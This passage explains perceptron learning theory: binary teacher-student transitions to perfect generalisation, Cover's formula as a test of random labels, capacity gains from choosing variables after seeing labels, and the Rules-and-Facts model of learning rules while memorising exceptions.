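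The peak occurs at the fitting threshold of the particular loss. The hinge and logistic losses have no peak in this model because a student can always fit a teacher's labels, so there is no threshold to reach. A penalty on long weight vectors also removes the peak. For the square loss with inputs scaled to length one, Aubin and colleagues found that the best penalty at every load is (λ/2)|w|² with λ ≈ 0.571.

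### Binary weights and the jump to perfect generalisation

If teacher and student both have binary weights, the student can identify the teacher exactly from a finite number of points per weight. Call any other binary vector that fits the data a rival. A vector that differs from the teacher in k weights makes an angle θₖ with it, where cos θₖ = 1 − 2k/n, and agrees with it on all m points with probability (1 − θₖ/π)ᵐ. The average number of rivals is therefore

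Σ (n choose k) (1 − θₖ/π)ᵐ, summed over k from 1 to n.

For Gaussian inputs, the average number of rivals (other binary vectors that fit the data) tends to zero at loads above about 1.45 points per weight. The teacher is then almost certainly the only binary vector that fits, so any binary student with a perfect fit makes no mistakes on new points. Rivals that differ from the teacher in the sign of one weight are the last to disappear, but with 1,000 weights and 1,500 points, their average number is below 10⁻¹⁰.

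In *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Baum and Lyuu (1991) proved that, for inputs of plus and minus ones at a load of 2.0821, the probability that any rival exists shrinks exponentially in √n. Their numerical results suggested that the conclusion holds down to a load of 1.5.

As with random labels, the average count overstates the typical number. In 1990 Györgyi used the replica method to locate the transition at a load of about 1.245. Barbier and colleagues proved the replica formula behind such predictions. (They quote the transition as 1.249, but evaluating the formula numerically gives 1.245.)

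The test error drops abruptly to zero at this point. Just below the transition, a typical solution agrees with the teacher on about 85% of the weights and misclassifies about 25% of new points. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* compares the drop to a first-order transition in solid-state physics, such as melting. The drop is abrupt because solutions rarely have close neighbours here either, so the typical solutions that remain are far from the teacher until the last of them disappears.

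Finding the teacher takes more data than ruling out every other solution. The teacher is the only solution above a load of 1.245, but approximate message passing reaches perfect generalisation only above about 1.493. Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that finds the teacher between these loads and tended to conjecture that none exists.

Combined with the capacity for random labels, these results divide the loads into three ranges:

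| Load | Random labels | Labels from a binary teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.833 | a perfect fit exists | exponentially many perfect fits |
| 0.833 to 1.245 | no perfect fit | exponentially many perfect fits |
| Above 1.245 | no perfect fit | the teacher alone fits |

In the middle range, a perfect fit shows that the labels are not random, but it does not identify the rule. A typical student there still gets at least a quarter of new points wrong.

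The width of this range depends on the model. Barbier and colleagues also consider a binary neuron that outputs +1 when the absolute value of its weighted sum, divided by √n, exceeds 0.674 and −1 otherwise, so that both labels are equally likely. Its optimal test error drops abruptly from 50% to zero at a load of 1. No binary teacher could be identified with less data, since n binary weights contain n bits and each label supplies at most one. The first moment method shows that random labels cannot be fitted above a load of 1, so this model has no middle range.

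The range between the most random targets a student can memorise and the number of pairs it needs to recover the teacher is also nearly empty for the token model of Bocchi and colleagues, when the output has to match the target direction exactly. With p coordinates per token, each pair gives p−1 equations for the p² weights at a position, so the student recovers the teacher above p²/(p−1) pairs per position. For p = 64, that is about 65.0 pairs, and random targets can be memorised up to about 64.5.

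### When a perfect fit is evidence of a rule

Cover's formula lets us use a perfect fit to test whether labels are random. Suppose a neuron with 100 real weights and no bias separates 300 labelled points. If the labels were coin tosses, the probability of this would equal that of getting at most 99 heads in 299 tosses, or about 2.6 in a billion. We can therefore reject random labelling. With 150 points, the neuron would almost certainly have fitted random labels as well, so a perfect fit is almost no evidence against them. A perfect fit becomes significant at the 5% level at about 225 points.

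Binary weights need fewer points, because the chance that n binary weights can fit random labels on m points is at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. For 100 weights and 120 points, this chance is below one in a million.

The test only rules out labels assigned by coin toss. The true rule may not be a hyperplane, and the neuron may still predict new points poorly. The calculation for real weights also assumes that the points are in general position and, if the neuron has a bias, that both labels are equally likely.

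#### Choosing variables after seeing the labels

A more common mistake is to count only the weights in the final model. Researchers often measure many variables, search for a small set that separates two classes, and report the result. Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025), in *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection*, asked how many random labels a neuron can fit using only a fraction ρ of N variables, chosen to fit as many labels as possible.

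If the variables are chosen without using the labels, Cover's result applies and the limit is 2ρN points. Using the labels to choose the variables raises this limit. For example, split 1,000 independent variables into ten sets of 100. For 220 points with random labels, each set has a 9% chance of separating the classes. These chances are independent, so at least one set succeeds about 60% of the time. There are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose 100 variables out of 1,000, most of them overlapping, and the best of these can do much better than the best of ten.

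Even a crude method of choosing variables can greatly reduce the training error. With 300 randomly labelled points and variables that are pure noise, Hebb's rule misclassifies 28% of the training points when it uses 100 arbitrary variables. It misclassifies about 11% when it uses the 100 variables, out of 1,000, that correlate most strongly with the labels.

Xu and colleagues estimate the new limit with the replica method, by counting the sets of variables for which suitable weights exist. Nearly all sets have such weights at loads up to 2ρ. Above 2ρ, typical sets don't, but exponentially many others still do, and the limit is the load at which the last of these disappears. The calculation assumes replica symmetry, which fails above 2ρ, so they describe the values as approximate. In simulations with 64, 128 and 256 variables, a greedy algorithm that adds one variable at a time also fitted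 more than 2ρN points, though fewer than the calculation predicts.

Multiplying Cover's probability by the number of ways to choose the variables gives a cautious test. For 100 variables out of 1,000, the product becomes small only beyond about 930 points, compared with 225 when the variables are fixed in advance. This may overstate the number of points required, because overlapping sets of variables tend to fit, or fail to fit, the same labels. Cover's formula applies without this correction if the variables are chosen on one data set and tested for a perfect fit on another.

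### Learning a rule and memorising exceptions

Many tasks require both learning a rule and memorising exceptions. English verbs mostly follow a rule for the past tense, but a speaker has to memorise that "go" becomes "went". Farné and colleagues study how well one classifier can do both in their Rules-and-Facts model, where a teacher labels most of the points and the remaining fraction ε gets random labels. They call the randomly labelled points facts, and measure the fraction of facts that the trained classifier gets wrong and its disagreement with the teacher on new points.

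Nothing in the training data marks which points are facts, so during training the student can't distinguish them from noise in the teacher's labels. Most studies of noisy labels don't penalise a model for failing to memorise the noise, but the evaluation here requires the student to memorise the facts.

A single neuron cannot do both well. If it adopts the teacher's weights, it gets half of the facts wrong. To fit everything, it has to turn away from the teacher, and this is possible only up to the load α that solves

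α · [ ½ − ((1−ε)/π) · arctan(α(1−ε)/π) ] = 1.

The shortfall calculation for logistic regression gives the same equation, if we let the teacher's label be wrong with probability ε/2. Its solutions are:

| Share of facts | Points per weight | Facts per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 8.5 | 0.09 |

Points that follow the rule are easier to fit than facts, but they still use up capacity, so a neuron can memorise far fewer facts when facts make up a smaller share of the data. When 10% of the points are facts, a neuron that only just fits all the data is wrong on about 24% of new points.

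Models with many more weights can avoid most of this conflict. Farné and colleagues analyse kernel methods, such as a very wide layer of random neurons with a trained output. These methods predict a label from the similarity K between a new input and each training input. For random inputs in high dimension, only the strengths of the kernel's linear part, μ₁², and nonlinear part, μ⋆², matter. Two different random inputs are almost orthogonal, so the nonlinear part adds almost nothing to their similarity, but it adds μ⋆² to the similarity of an input with itself. The model can therefore correct its answer at one training point with hardly any effect elsewhere. This lets it memorise any number of facts per input coordinate, as long as the penalty λ on its weights is close to zero.

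For the square loss, the nonlinear part affects the learning of the rule exactly as an extra penalty would. The test error is lowest when

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² · ( π/(2(1−ε)²) − 1 ).

Without facts, the right-hand side is 0.571μ₁², the best penalty for a single neuron. The equation shows when one model can do both tasks:

- If μ⋆² equals the right-hand side, the best penalty is zero. The model remembers every fact and has the lowest test error that any of these kernels can achieve.
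- If μ⋆² is smaller, the lowest test error requires a positive penalty, which makes the model forget some facts.
- If μ⋆² is larger, the model remembers every fact but learns the rule less well than it could.

With 10% facts, the ideal ratio of μ⋆² to μ₁² is 0.94. The actual ratio is 0.36 for the kernel of a wide random layer of ReLUs and 0.09 for the kernel of one that uses the smooth error function, so the ReLU kernel requires a smaller trade-off. For the hinge loss, no kernel achieves both optima exactly, though some come close.

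Remembering the facts in this way makes the test error fall more slowly at large loads. With the square loss, it falls like 1/√α, while the best possible error for learning the rule alone falls like 1/α. Farné and colleagues conjecture the same slow rate for the hinge loss whenever there are facts, and do not settle whether any network can reach the faster rate while remembering all of them.

Farné and colleagues also built a version of the task from CIFAR-10 photographs, in which cats and dogs keep labels that follow their class and each car gets a random label. One training set had 6,144 images, including 1,228 cars. They trained convolutional networks on it, froze everything except the output neuron, and refitted that neuron with different penalties. When the earlier layers kept their random initial weights, the penalty with the lowest test error on cats and dogs made the network get many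 of the cars' labels wrong. Training a two-layer network reduced both errors but did not remove the trade-off between them. With a trained four-layer network, the output neuron that was best at telling new cats from dogs also gave every car its random label. The experiment does not establish that depth was the cause, and the theory, which assumes a fixed kernel, does not explain how training produces a representation that allows both.
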